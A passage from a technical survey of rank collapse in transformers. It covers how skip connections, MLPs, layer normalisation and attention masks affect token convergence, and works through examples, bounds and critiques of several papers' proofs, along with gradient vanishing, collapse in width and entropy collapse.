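| 1 | 0.122 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.0018 | 0.852 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 0.000000006 | 1.381 | 0.290 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 173 | 0.192 |
| 100 | almost 0 | $2\times10^{29}$ | 0.069 |

With $v = 1$, attention adds to the existing difference and the tokens move apart. Once $a$ is large, $\tanh(a^2)$ is close to 1 and the distance doubles at every layer. Each attention layer on a path multiplies the path's contribution by $\tanh(a^2)$, so long paths then contribute almost as much as short ones. Long paths also outnumber short ones, so short paths don't dominate in this network.

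With $v = -1$, attention reduces the difference between the tokens, so they converge. When $a$ is small, each layer changes it to about $a - a^3$, so $1/a^2$ grows by about 2 per layer. After $l$ layers, $a$ is therefore close to $1/\sqrt{2l}$, and making the distance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many layers.

A skip connection can also speed up the collapse. If the pair starts at ±2 and $v$ is −1, each token attends almost entirely to itself, so the layer subtracts nearly all of the token's value from it and leaves the pair at about ±0.0013. Without the skip connection, the tokens would swap signs but keep 99.9 per cent of their separation.

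The slow convergence of nearby tokens follows from a more general bound. In the token-by-token derivation for attention-only networks, the outputs of a head for any two tokens differ by at most $2\kappa\rho^3$, where $\rho$ is the length of the longest remainder and $\kappa = \|W_{QK}\|\,\|W_V\|/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two tokens. The remainders from the mean are no longer than $D$, and the skip connection keeps the old distance in the sum, so

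$$D_{\text{next}} \ge D - 2\kappa D^3.$$

One layer therefore removes at most a fraction $2\kappa D^2$ of the largest distance. With $\kappa = 1$ and $D = 0.1$, this is 2 per cent, and the fraction shrinks as the tokens approach each other. The estimate that proves cubic collapse without skip connections also proves that, with them, the distance between nearby tokens shrinks no faster than roughly $1/\sqrt{4\kappa l}$. With several heads, $\kappa$ is the sum of their individual values. Like the original derivation, this one requires full attention without RoPE. It also guarantees nothing for tokens that are far apart, such as the pair at ±2.

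*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that a hidden state carried between attention layers mitigates rank collapse even when the skip connections are removed.

### When the distance survives but the angle closes

The distance between two tokens can stay the same while they become nearly indistinguishable relative to their length. Suppose the tokens are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the value matrix in each layer keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. Every weighted average of the values is then (1, 0). The skip connection adds this to each token, giving (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and the next layer gives (4, 0.5) and (4, −0.5). After ten layers the first coordinate is 1,024, and the tokens are still 1 apart.

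The distance between the tokens stays at 1, so the deviation doesn't change, but the cosine between them rises from 0.6 to 0.9999995. If the model rescales both vectors to length 1, they end up less than a thousandth apart. The bound on $D$ therefore doesn't rule out collapse in networks that normalise their tokens.

### Adjusting the strength of the skip connection

In *Lambda-Skip Connections*, Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024) looked for a guarantee that covers normalised networks. In their layer, the skip connection multiplies the input by a number $\lambda$ before adding it, and every token vector is then divided by its length. The standard skip connection has $\lambda = 1$. Their theorem also covers state-space models, which mix tokens through a recurrence instead of softmax attention.

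Let $\mu$ be the deviation, measured as the square root of its summed squared entries, and let $a$ now be the share of $\mu^2$ that each layer should preserve. The theorem requires

$$\lambda^2 > a\,(SC + |\lambda|)^2,$$

where $S$ and $C$ bound the sizes of the value and attention matrices in the same norm. If the initial deviation is large enough as well, $\mu^2$ after $L$ layers is at least $a^L$ times its initial value. The condition on $\lambda$ is equivalent to

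$$|\lambda| > \frac{\sqrt a}{1-\sqrt a}\,SC.$$

Arangath Joseph and colleagues take $C = \sqrt n$ for attention over $n$ tokens. With 128 tokens, $S = 1$ and $a = 0.9$, the skip strength must exceed about 209.

The requirement on the initial deviation is much harder to meet. Positive $\lambda$ requires

$$\mu^2 \ge \frac{1}{a^L}\cdot\frac{2\lambda n d\,SC}{\lambda^2 - a\,(SC+\lambda)^2}.$$

If the tokens have length 1, $\mu^2$ is at most $n$. With 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, the condition therefore requires a $\lambda$ above half a million for any $a$. Arangath Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is too conservative and that much smaller values of $\lambda$ work in practice.

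The proof also has two gaps. One step assumes that normalisation reduces the deviation by at most a factor equal to the longest token's length. This is false for the tokens (1, 0) and (2, 0), which differ before normalisation and are identical afterwards. For negative $\lambda$, another step has the wrong sign and would imply that an attention layer can make identical tokens different, which is impossible.

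A simpler argument recovers a guarantee for attention. Let $s$ be the largest factor by which a value matrix can stretch a vector. The tokens have length 1, so one head's output for a token has length at most $s$. Adding this output to a vector of length $|\lambda|$ and rescaling the sum moves the token by at most $2s/|\lambda|$, apart from a change of sign that affects all tokens if $\lambda$ is negative. Over $L$ layers, the distance between two tokens can thus fall by at most

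$$\frac{4sL}{|\lambda|}.$$

With $s = 1$, 12 layers and $\lambda = 96$, the loss is at most 0.5, but each layer can then change a token by only about 2 per cent of its length.

No fixed positive strength gives a guarantee for unlimited depth across all these architectures. Arangath Joseph and colleagues give an example with two tokens in a simplified state-space model. If the angle between the tokens starts below 90 degrees, each layer multiplies its tangent by

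$$\frac{1+\lambda}{2+\lambda}.$$

This factor is 2/3 for the standard strength of $\lambda = 1$ and 11/12 for $\lambda = 10$. The tokens converge for every positive $\lambda$, but more slowly when $\lambda$ is large. They avoid collapse if $\lambda$ is below −1.5, because attention and the skip connection then counteract each other.

The researchers removed the gates from a trained Mamba-2, a state-space model with 2 billion parameters, and gave it skip connections of various strengths $\lambda$. They fed it 32 Wikipedia excerpts and measured the relative deviation after each of its 64 layers. The tokens collapsed when $|\lambda|$ was small, including at $\lambda = 1$, and remained distinct at larger values. But Mamba-2 had been trained with its gates, so this doesn't show that a model trained with ordinary skip connections would collapse. In tests that kept the full architectures of Mamba-2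 and ALBERT, the deviation was also very low when $\lambda$ was close to 0.

They also trained eight-layer transformers from scratch to classify small images, which tests whether a stronger skip connection helps a model that has learned to use it:

| Skip strength $\lambda$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (per cent) | 38.61 | 35.89 | 10.00 | 40.22 | 38.90 |

The model with standard-strength skip connections did best, and only the model with none did no better than random guessing. The researchers attribute this failure to rank collapse, but skip connections also help gradients reach early layers, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

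The strength of the skip connection matters only relative to what attention adds. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* therefore recommends choosing that strength together with the scale of the initial weights. In training runs by Hofmann and Mäder, weakening the skip connection caused collapse, but increasing the initial weight scale while keeping the skip connection intact did not.

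### Small weights and unused depth

The 2025 preprint that argued for large weights over skip connections describes a drawback of making attention weak. Its theorem states that if the query, key and value matrices in an attention network with skip connections all have size at most $\eta$, some single-layer network approximates its output. For a fixed number of layers and heads, the error is at most proportional to $\eta$ times the size of the input. The preprint calls this *layer collapse*.

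A direct calculation shows why such a network exists. If one measures size by the largest row sum of absolute values, averaging can't increase it, and a value matrix of size $\eta$ multiplies it by at most $\eta$. The whole network therefore changes its input by at most

$$\big((1+H\eta)^L - 1\big)\,\|X\|_\infty.$$

For 12 layers with 12 heads each and $\eta = 0.001$, this is about 15 per cent of the input's size. The single-layer network can be the one with zero value weights, which returns its input.

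Layer collapse is thus very different from rank collapse. In a network that returns its input, depth is useless but the tokens stay as distinct as they were, so there is no rank collapse, as the preprint notes. The theorem also weakens as depth grows, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

Large weights don't guarantee distinct tokens either. In the two-token example with a skip connection and $v = -1$, one layer moves a pair at ±0.5 to ±0.378 when the query-key weight is 1, and to about ±0.0003 when it is 16.

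### Does a higher rank rule out collapse?

*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) makes the stronger claim that skip connections "generically obstruct" rank collapse in models such as BERT, even without MLPs. Its theorem covers one attention layer with a skip connection and fixed weights, and states that almost every input matrix below full rank produces an output of higher rank.

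"Almost every" means that the exceptions have volume zero in the space of all $n \times d$ matrices. But the matrices with less than the maximum rank have volume zero in this space, just as a line has no area in a plane. The theorem is only about these matrices, so its exceptions would have volume zero whatever the layer did. It would hold even for a layer that returned its input unchanged or set every token to zero.

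The proof doesn't remove this difficulty. For each rank $r$ below the maximum, Cirrincione defines a bad set of rank-$r$ inputs whose outputs have rank at most $r$. An output has rank at most $r$ exactly when every $(r+1) \times (r+1)$ submatrix has determinant zero. These determinants are analytic functions of the input, and an analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero.

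The last step is to find one input outside the bad set. Cirrincione uses a matrix with a single non-zero token, which has rank 1 and whose output has rank 2 for almost all value and output weights. But the bad set contains no matrices of maximum rank, so any of those would also work. The example is therefore unnecessary for the theorem as stated, and it doesn't show that rank usually rises for matrices below maximum rank.

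One could repair the argument by measuring volume within the set of rank-$r$ matrices. This set is a connected, smooth surface, so a single rank-$r$ input whose output has a higher rank would show that the exceptions have zero volume within it. Cirrincione's example is such an input for rank 1. For higher ranks, the proof gives a similar matrix but not its output. A repaired theorem would also have to exclude some weights, since no input gains rank when the value weights are all zero.

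Skip connections cannot reverse complete collapse. Identical tokens, such as those in a prompt that repeats a single token, all receive the same update, so adding it to each token leaves them identical.

A theorem about almost every input matrix need not apply to any actual prompt. A vocabulary is finite, so only countably many token matrices can enter the first layer, and a countable set has volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this problem by proving their theorem for fixed prompts and randomly drawn weights.

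Cirrincione also gives a valid proof that a fixed matrix of less than full rank gains rank with probability 1 when one adds a random matrix drawn from a distribution with a density. But as Cirrincione points out, attention computes its update from the input, so the update isn't an independent random matrix. The theorem about attention was meant to close this gap.

Exact rank is a poor measure of collapse. If a layer turned the tokens (1, 0) and (2, 0) into (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), it would raise the rank from 1 to 2 but make the distance between them a thousand times smaller. Arangath Joseph and colleagues also reject exact rank, because the output has full rank with probability 1 after any finite number of layers.

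Cirrincione concludes that doubly exponential collapse can't occur with a skip connection. The bound on $D$ supports this for nearby tokens in layers without normalisation, but tokens can still converge more slowly. In the two-token example with $v = -1$, the distance between the tokens tends to zero even though the token matrix has rank 1, the maximum possible, at every layer.

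## The effect of MLPs, layer normalisation and attention masks

Besides the skip connection, a layer's MLP, normalisation and attention mask affect how fast tokens converge. The MLP and normalisation act on each token vector separately, and the mask determines which tokens attention can mix. Each can slow collapse, and normalisation can prevent it for some weights, but none of the three prevents it for all weights and inputs.

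### How MLPs change the distance between tokens

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Formally, it is the smallest $\lambda$ such that $\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le \lambda\|x-y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. Dong and colleagues put an MLP after the attention heads, without skip connections, and assumed that its Lipschitz constant in their composite norm is at most $\lambda$ in every layer. With $c = 4\beta H/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$ as before and an initial deviation of $r$ in that norm, the deviation after $L$ layers is then at most

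$$(\lambda c)^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r^{3^L}.$$

The proof adds one step to the argument for attention alone. The output of attention lies close to a matrix with identical rows. An MLP applies the same function to each row, so identical rows stay identical, and the distance from such a matrix grows by at most a factor of $\lambda$. The constant therefore grows by a factor of $\lambda$, but the exponent $3^L$ stays the same.

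Dong and colleagues conclude that more powerful MLPs slow the convergence. The bound doesn't prove this, because a larger $\lambda$ only allows a larger deviation. The function $f(x) = 100\max(0, x-0.5)$, an MLP with a single hidden unit, has a Lipschitz constant of 100 but treats different pairs of tokens very differently:

| Two tokens before the MLP | After the MLP |
|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0 and 1 |
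| 0.30 and 0.40 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 and 0 |

The MLP enlarges the first difference a hundredfold and erases the second. A skip connection around the MLP would preserve the second difference, but applying the same function to each token separately cannot separate the third pair, whose tokens are identical. The stretching also magnifies noise, so an error of 0.001 in the token at 0.51 becomes 0.1. Dong and colleagues mention this loss of robustness, and add that large Lipschitz constants may make training harder by increasing the variance of the gradients.

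An upper bound can, however, show that a given MLP is too weak to stop the collapse. In the token-by-token derivation, if the longest remainder has length $\rho$ before attention, it has length at most $\kappa\rho^3$ afterwards. If $\lambda$ is now the MLP's Lipschitz constant in ordinary vector length, the MLP raises this bound to at most $\lambda\kappa\rho^3$, so the tokens converge once $\rho$ is below $1/\sqrt{\lambda\kappa}$. With $\kappa = 1$, this threshold is 0.1 for $\lambda = 100$, and an MLP would need $\lambda$ to be at least 10,000 to keep a remainder of 0.01 from shrinking.

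Experiments by Dong and colleagues gave mixed results on whether MLPs prevent convergence. Adding an MLP to the layer they had trained to move two points around a circle stopped the convergence or slowed it drastically. Unlike the skip connection, the MLP did this without slowing the points' movement. But MLPs did not visibly help in the language models from which the researchers had removed the skip connections.

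At initialisation, MLPs have a small effect on token similarity, a measure on which 1 means complete collapse. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* calculates that, under its approximations, a SwiGLU block, the gated MLP common in current models, lowers similarity by at most about 0.011 per layer. With the same initial weights, the paper's formula for attention gives an increase of about 0.026 when a long sequence has a similarity of 0.5 and normalisation follows the skip connection.

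*Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) tested models of about 370 million parameters with seven attention layers in a row. Training was unstable even with skip connections, and at the higher of two learning rates the stable rank fell close to 1 in the early layers. Models with Mamba-2 layers in place of attention kept higher ranks. Because this comparison changes the type of mixing rather than putting MLPs back between the attention layers, it does not isolate the effect of the MLP. The paper also computes stable rank without subtracting the mean token, so a low value could reflect a large component shared by the tokens rather than small differences between them.

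An MLP can even make tokens converge without any attention. For example, if an MLP outputs $0.5(x_0 - x)$ for some fixed vector $x_0$, then with its skip connection it halves every token's distance from $x_0$. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) finds that as the feed-forward layer becomes stronger, it increasingly determines where tokens converge. A preliminary comparison with trained language models suggests that the MLP dominates attention in some regions of the vector space, probably small ones.

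Everett identifies another way MLPs could make vectors more alike. ReLU, the function $\max(0,x)$, never gives a negative output, so its average output is positive. If each block had only one matrix, placed before the ReLU, these positive averages would point in a similar direction at every layer and add up. In networks with random weights, their sum would come to dominate the representation. The second matrix, after the ReLU, prevents this because it maps each block's average to a different random direction.

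### MLPs and new feature directions

In Cirrincione's view, skip connections are generically enough to obstruct rank collapse, and the MLP's distinctive role is to create new feature directions. For example, the tokens (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) lie on a line. An MLP with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of the first coordinate and add it to the second, giving (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which span a plane. Applying the same linear map to each token could not do this, because the middle token would stay halfway between the other two.

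Cirrincione's abstract overstates the contrast by claiming that attention layers can't produce directions outside the span of the original tokens. If the value matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), attention with a skip connection turns a single token at (1, 0) into (1, 1), which is outside that span. Cirrincione's own proof about skip connections uses an input of this kind. The body of the paper claims only that attention can't generate such features as efficiently.

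Every differentiable function is linear to first order around any input, including an MLP with a smooth nonlinearity. The argument for the weaker claim relies on attention having this property, so it doesn't distinguish attention from such an MLP. The two do differ in a narrower way, on a sequence of one token. The attention weight is then always 1, so any stack of attention layers and skip connections without normalisation is a linear map, whereas an MLP can compute a nonlinear function even of a single token.

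Measurements inside language models partly support Cirrincione's view. *NerVE* (2026) found that most of the variance in MLPs' hidden values lay in a few directions before the nonlinearity and was spread more evenly after it. This doesn't show how much variety remains once the MLP's second matrix has mapped the hidden values back to the token vector.

Some trained MLPs are close to linear. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) fitted linear approximations to individual blocks. In the first block of a Pythia model, the approximation explained 92 per cent of the total output variance and 89 per cent of the variance for the median feature. In a block of GPT-2, it explained 99.6 per cent of the total but only 16 per cent for the median feature, because a single direction accounted for almost all the variance. A block can therefore have a high overall score even if it changes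 most features nonlinearly.

### Three claims about layer normalisation

Dong and colleagues state that layer normalisation "plays no role" in preventing rank collapse. They write it as multiplying the token matrix from the right by a diagonal matrix, which they absorb into the weights, and they reason that this multiplication can't increase the matrix's rank.

Wu and colleagues point out that the diagonal matrix representing layer normalisation belongs on the left, not the right, because it must divide each token by its own standard deviation. A diagonal matrix on the right rescales each coordinate by the same factor for all tokens. Multiplying from the left doesn't increase rank either, so the conclusion about exact rank still holds. But it doesn't follow that the deviation keeps shrinking. As the outputs get smaller, normalisation multiplies them by larger and larger factors, so no fixed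 $\beta$ can bound the combined weights.

The two tokens at $a$ and $-a$ never converge if each is divided by its length after attention. Attention with unit weights moves them to $\pm a\tanh(a^2)$, and the division then puts them at ±1. Every later layer returns them to ±1.

This pair is exceptional, however. Wu and colleagues studied attention followed by rescaling each token to length 1, without mean subtraction, skip connections or MLPs. They proved that tokens converge exponentially under four conditions:

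- The value matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths and angles.
- The query and key matrices stay bounded.
- The mask lets every token reach every other, directly or over several layers.
- The initial tokens are linearly independent, which requires $n \le d$.

Placing the opposite pair in a plane and tilting one token slightly makes the tokens linearly independent, and the theorem then implies that they collapse under full attention. Under a causal mask, tokens also collapse exponentially if no two initial tokens have a negative cosine similarity.

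With other value matrices, normalisation can prevent collapse. In an example by Wu and colleagues, two tokens attend under a causal mask, and the second splits its attention equally between the first token and itself. With their parameter set to 2, the value matrix maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, 2x_1+x_2)$. The first token starts at (0, 1) and stays there. The second starts at (−1, 0), and the table shows how it moves.

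| Layers | Second token, with normalisation | Second token, without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | (−0.707, −0.707) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | (−0.533, −0.846) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| 3 | (−0.505, −0.863) | (−0.125, 0.125) |
| 10 | (−0.500, −0.866) | (−0.001, 0.979) |

Averaging pulls the second token towards the first, but the value matrix turns the second token's negative first coordinate into a push the other way. Without normalisation, that coordinate halves at every layer, so the push fades and the tokens converge. Normalisation restores the token's length, so the push stays strong enough to balance the pull and the tokens remain separate. With the first token fixed at (0, 1), five-twelfths of the second token's starting directions lead to this separated state, and almost all the others lead to collapse.

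Wu and colleagues generalise the example to longer sequences under a causal mask. For suitable weights, there are at least $2^k$ fixed configurations of rank $k$ for every $k$ from 1 to the smaller of $n$ and $d$. They also prove that a set of inputs with positive volume does not converge to rank 1, but they do not prove that these inputs reach a particular higher rank. In simulations, tokens reached the fixed configurations only from relatively small regions.

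In this construction, the tokens can have full rank and still lie almost along a single line, though they may point in opposite directions. For ten tokens, the weights that provide fixed configurations of every rank also give a full-rank one whose stable rank, computed without subtracting the mean, is below 1.01.

Cirrincione's claim concerns a single application of LayerNorm. The affine rank of a set of tokens is the dimension of the smallest point, line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that contains them all. Cirrincione states that LayerNorm preserves it exactly if

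- no token has equal values in all its coordinates,
- the all-ones vector is not a linear combination of the tokens,
- no learned scale is zero, and
- the list of the tokens' standard deviations is not a linear combination of the columns of the token matrix after mean subtraction.

The tokens (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (1, 1, −2) meet all four conditions and lie on a line. Without a learned scale and shift, LayerNorm turns them into about (1.22, −1.22, 0), (1.22, 0, −1.22) and (0.71, 0.71, −1.41). These no longer lie on a line, so the affine rank rises from 1 to 2. This happens because LayerNorm puts all tokens on a sphere, and a line meets a sphere in at most two points.

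The conditions are also less mild than Cirrincione suggests. Together, the second and fourth exclude every token matrix of full rank, and a matrix of random token vectors has full rank with probability 1.

Cirrincione's companion claim about ordinary matrix rank is correct under the stated conditions when the learned shift is zero. The RMSNorm case is simpler, because multiplying a matrix's non-zero rows by non-zero numbers never changes its rank.

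This result is consistent with that of Wu and colleagues. In their two-token example, the token matrix has rank 2 at every layer with or without normalisation, but the tokens converge only without it. An operation can therefore preserve rank at each step and still change the limit. Cirrincione overstates the result in concluding that LayerNorm neither contributes to collapse nor mitigates it.

### Normalisation with skip connections

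With skip connections, it matters where normalisation is placed. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues analysed this in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025), using full attention with identity query, key and value matrices and no MLPs, and treating depth as a continuous time $t$. They followed the directions of the token vectors, since models usually normalise these vectors before the output matrix.

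Tokens with random starting directions converge to a single direction with probability 1 if normalisation follows the skip connection, as in the original transformer. They also converge if normalisation comes before attention, as in most current models, at least when the number of tokens $n$ is less than $e^b$, where $b$ is a factor that multiplies the attention scores.

For tokens that start at right angles to each other, the rate at which the cosine grows with depth $t$ eventually falls as $e^{-2t}$ in the first design and as $1/t^3$ in the second, so the distance between two directions shrinks as $e^{-t}$ or as $1/t$. Making that distance ten times smaller takes about 2.3 further units of depth in the first design and ten times the depth in the second. The second design is slower because its token vectors grow longer as the layers add to them, so each new update turns them less.

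Wu and colleagues ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through each of several BERT variants and also found that normalisation matters, but not always by itself. In randomly initialised networks, attention alone drove the deviation towards zero, while adding normalisation kept it well above zero. In pretrained networks, normalisation helped in combination with other components, such as skip connections. Complete trained models, including GPT-2 and T5, effectively preserved full rank, even as the average absolute cosine between tokens rose with depth.

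### How masks slow convergence

Wu and colleagues also generalised the exponential bound for attention without normalisation to other masks. There must be a central token that every other token can reach, either directly or through a chain of tokens over several layers. Every token must also attend to itself, and the limits on the weight matrices from the full-attention case still apply. If the farthest token is $r$ steps from the central one and $\epsilon$ is the smallest permitted attention weight, the deviation after $t$ layers is at most

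$$C(1-\epsilon^r)^{t/r}.$$

If we leave aside the value matrices, the bound holds because every token gets at least a share $\epsilon^r$ of its content from the central token over $r$ layers. All tokens have this share in common, so they can differ only in the remaining $1-\epsilon^r$.

Under a causal mask, the first token is central and $r = 1$. The first token never changes in this simplified setting, so the others converge to it. A sliding window, which limits each token to itself and a few predecessors, still connects later tokens to the first indirectly, but $r$ is larger. For example, the table gives the fourth token's distance from the first when four tokens have the values 0, 1, 1 and 1 and each attends equally to all the tokens its mask allows.

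| Layers | Full causal mask | Window: itself and one predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.479 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.280 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0029 | 0.055 |

With the window, the first token can't influence the fourth until the third layer. Local attention slows the collapse by slowing the movement of information, which may be a disadvantage if a task depends on distant tokens. Under a window of 4,096 tokens, information from the first token of a 100,000-token text needs 25 layers to reach the last. In Olmo 3, the full-attention layers let tokens attend directly to distant ones.

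The bound can be very loose. For $n$ tokens with equal attention under a full causal mask, $\epsilon$ is $1/n$, which suggests that the number of layers needed for collapse grows in proportion to $n$. But if the first token is 0 and all others start at 1, the last token's distance from the first after $t$ layers is approximately $(n-1)/2^t$ for large $t$. Doubling the sequence length then delays collapse by only about one layer.

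Without a central token, collapse need not be complete. If a mask divides a sequence into two blocks that never attend to each other, the tokens can converge to a different vector in each block. The masks in the BERT experiments did not divide sequences this way. When Wu and colleagues removed everything but attention from the networks, the deviation fell exponentially under all four masks they tried, but more slowly under the more local ones.

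## Rank collapse at initialisation and during training

When tokens become nearly equal, a network also loses the ability to learn where to attend. If all value vectors are the same, every weighted average of them is the same too, so changing the attention weights has no effect. The gradients of the query and key matrices, which determine those weights, therefore shrink towards zero as the tokens converge. Training adjusts each parameter in proportion to its gradient, the derivative of the prediction error with respect to that parameter, so it barely changes these matrices.

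### Why query and key gradients vanish

A head's output for token $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j p_{ij}v_j$. If a small change to the query or key weights changes the scores by $\delta s_{ij}$, the output changes by

$$\delta o_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\,(\delta s_{ij}-\overline{\delta s}_i)\,v_j = \sum_j p_{ij}\,(\delta s_{ij}-\overline{\delta s}_i)(v_j-o_i),$$

where $\overline{\delta s}_i$ is the average of the score changes, weighted by $p_{ij}$. The second step is valid because the coefficients of the value vectors sum to zero, so subtracting $o_i$ from every $v_j$ changes nothing.

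The factor $v_j - o_i$ is small when the tokens are close together. Without RoPE, the factor $\delta s_{ij}-\overline{\delta s}_i$ is small too, because the common part of the tokens shifts all scores of token $i$ equally. The gradient is then proportional to the square of the deviation. With RoPE, scores can differ by position even for identical tokens, so only $v_j - o_i$ is sure to be small.

*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis et al., 2022) proves that the expected squared gradients of a layer's query and key matrices are zero if all its input tokens are identical. The proof assumes uniform attention, where every token gives each of the $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$. An input matrix of rank 1 is not enough for this result, because attention can still give different weights to tokens such as (1, 0) and (2, 0).

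For $n$ tokens of equal norm whose pairwise cosine similarity is $\rho$, the derivative of the attention output with respect to the query matrix has a typical size proportional to $1-\rho$, which shrinks as the tokens align. For the value matrix, the typical size is proportional to $\sqrt{1+\rho(n-1)}$, which grows as they align. When a layer has nearly collapsed, training can therefore still change what information the tokens pass on, but can hardly change which tokens attend to which.

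### How random networks align their tokens

Noci and colleagues showed that an untrained network reaches rank collapse despite its skip connections. Under uniform attention, a head adds the same vector to every token, so only the part the tokens share grows.

Let $m$ be the squared length of the mean token, $v$ the average squared distance of the tokens from it, and $\alpha$ a number that multiplies the output of attention before it is added to the tokens. In expectation over random weights, each attention step multiplies $m$ by $1+\alpha^2$ and does not change $v$. The MLP, which the theorem treats as linear, increases both by the same factor. The ratio $m/v$ therefore doubles at every layer if $\alpha = 1$. The table applies this to 128 tokens that start at right angles to each other. It also gives the derivatives, as a fraction of their initial size, for tokens rescaled to a fixed length.

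| Layers | Average cosine | Derivative for queries | Derivative for values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 11.1 |
| 24 | 0.99999 | 0.000008 | 11.3 |

The remedy is to set $\alpha = 1/\sqrt L$ for a network of $L$ layers, which has much the same effect as strengthening the skip connection. The ratio $m/v$ then grows by a factor of $(1+1/L)^L$ over the whole network, which is always less than $e \approx 2.72$. In the example, the average cosine stays below 0.014 at any depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) recommends the same scaling and finds that dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training, also keeps the cosine below 1.

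Collapse in the later layers need not be permanent. The early layers still receive query and key gradients, and training those layers could make the inputs to later layers more varied. But when Noci and colleagues trained translation models of different depths, the deeper models had more difficulty escaping collapse.

They also tested their remedies on German-to-English translation with six encoder and six decoder layers. Plain gradient descent with normalisation after the skip connection reached 31.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Removing normalisation and scaling the branches raised this to 32.8, and adding a factor inside the softmax to enlarge the query and key gradients raised it to 35.7. With the original design, the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, reached 35.4. At this depth, the imbalance between gradients seems to have mattered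 more than the similarity of the tokens.

### Collapse in width

Sequence length can cause collapse as well as depth. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this collapse in width and trace it to the singular values of the attention matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. For a single layer with random query and key weights and input tokens of length 1 at right angles to each other, one can write the attention matrix as

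$$P = \tfrac1n\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top + E.$$

The first term is uniform attention, whose only non-zero singular value is 1. The entries of $E$ are nearly independent random numbers with a standard deviation of $\sigma/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the exponentiated scores divided by their mean. The largest singular value of $E$ is therefore about $2\sigma/\sqrt n$. With $\sigma = 1$, that is 0.2 for 100 tokens and 0.02 for 10,000, so the uniform term dominates $E$ more as the number of tokens grows.

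Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the tokens converge to a single point after one layer. Their theorem concerns the stable rank of $XX^\top$, which tends to 1 as $n$ grows. But the singular values of $XX^\top$ are the squares of those of $X$, so this measure makes the many small ones almost invisible. Together, the squared singular values of $E$ add up to about $\sigma^2$, however long the sequence is. The average cosine between output tokens therefore tends to

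$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2},$$

not to 1. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 0.37.

A second layer does bring the tokens together, because after the first layer they share a common part, which averaging preserves, while their individual parts mostly cancel out. If each layer draws its attention matrix independently, as the paper assumes for deep networks, the cosine after two layers is about $1/(1+\sigma^4/n)$. For 1,000 tokens and the same scores, this is 0.997. If the input tokens already share a common part, one layer is enough. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* derives this for spread-out attention in the limit of infinitely long sequences.

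The proposed correction subtracts $1/n$ from every attention weight, which removes the uniform part of attention and leaves $E$. This is equivalent to subtracting the mean value vector from each head's output. The stable rank then grows in proportion to $n$. If attention is exactly uniform, however, the corrected head outputs zero.

Nait Saada and colleagues measured rank collapse in untrained BERT-family models, using their own abstract as input. In their tests of random attention networks, the stable rank approached 1 as the input got longer, even with skip connections and layer normalisation. The correction prevented this and slowed the decline in stable rank with depth.

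The stable rank still declined with depth when each token attended only to itself. The tokens do not mix in this case, but repeated multiplication by random value matrices stretches one direction more than the others, so the tokens end up near a single line. Measured by stable rank, they have all collapsed, even though some point in opposite directions along that line.

Those tests involved no training, but *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* reports a preliminary experiment in which the same subtraction let a 30-layer BERT-style model learn in settings where standard attention failed. A decoder would need to subtract the mean of only the tokens seen so far, because the mean of the whole sequence would reveal information about later ones. The causal mask also makes collapse in width uneven, because early tokens average over fewer tokens than late ones do.

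### Entropy collapse

Attention can also fail by concentrating on too few tokens. Researchers measure this by the entropy of a token's attention weights,

$$-\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}.$$

The entropy of a token's attention weights over $n$ tokens equals $\log n$ when the weights are uniform and 0 when one token receives all the weight. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) reports that sharp drops in this entropy occur together with unstable training, in which the error oscillates and sometimes diverges.

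Rank collapse in a random network usually involves the opposite extreme, attention that is almost uniform. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* locates a boundary between the two for very long sequences. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of $\beta\sqrt{\log n}$. For tokens at right angles, in the paper's normalisation, the boundary is at $\beta = \sqrt2$. Below it, each token spreads its attention over more and more tokens as the sequence grows. Above it, the sum of the squared attention weights tends to

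$$1-\frac{\sqrt2}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 2\sqrt2$ this is one half, as if each token divided its attention equally between two others, regardless of the total number of tokens. The tokens stay distinct, but the random initial weights determine which tokens receive the attention, and training has difficulty changing this. A typical initial standard deviation of 1 corresponds to $\beta \approx 0.38$ for 1,000 tokens, well inside the region where attention is spread out.

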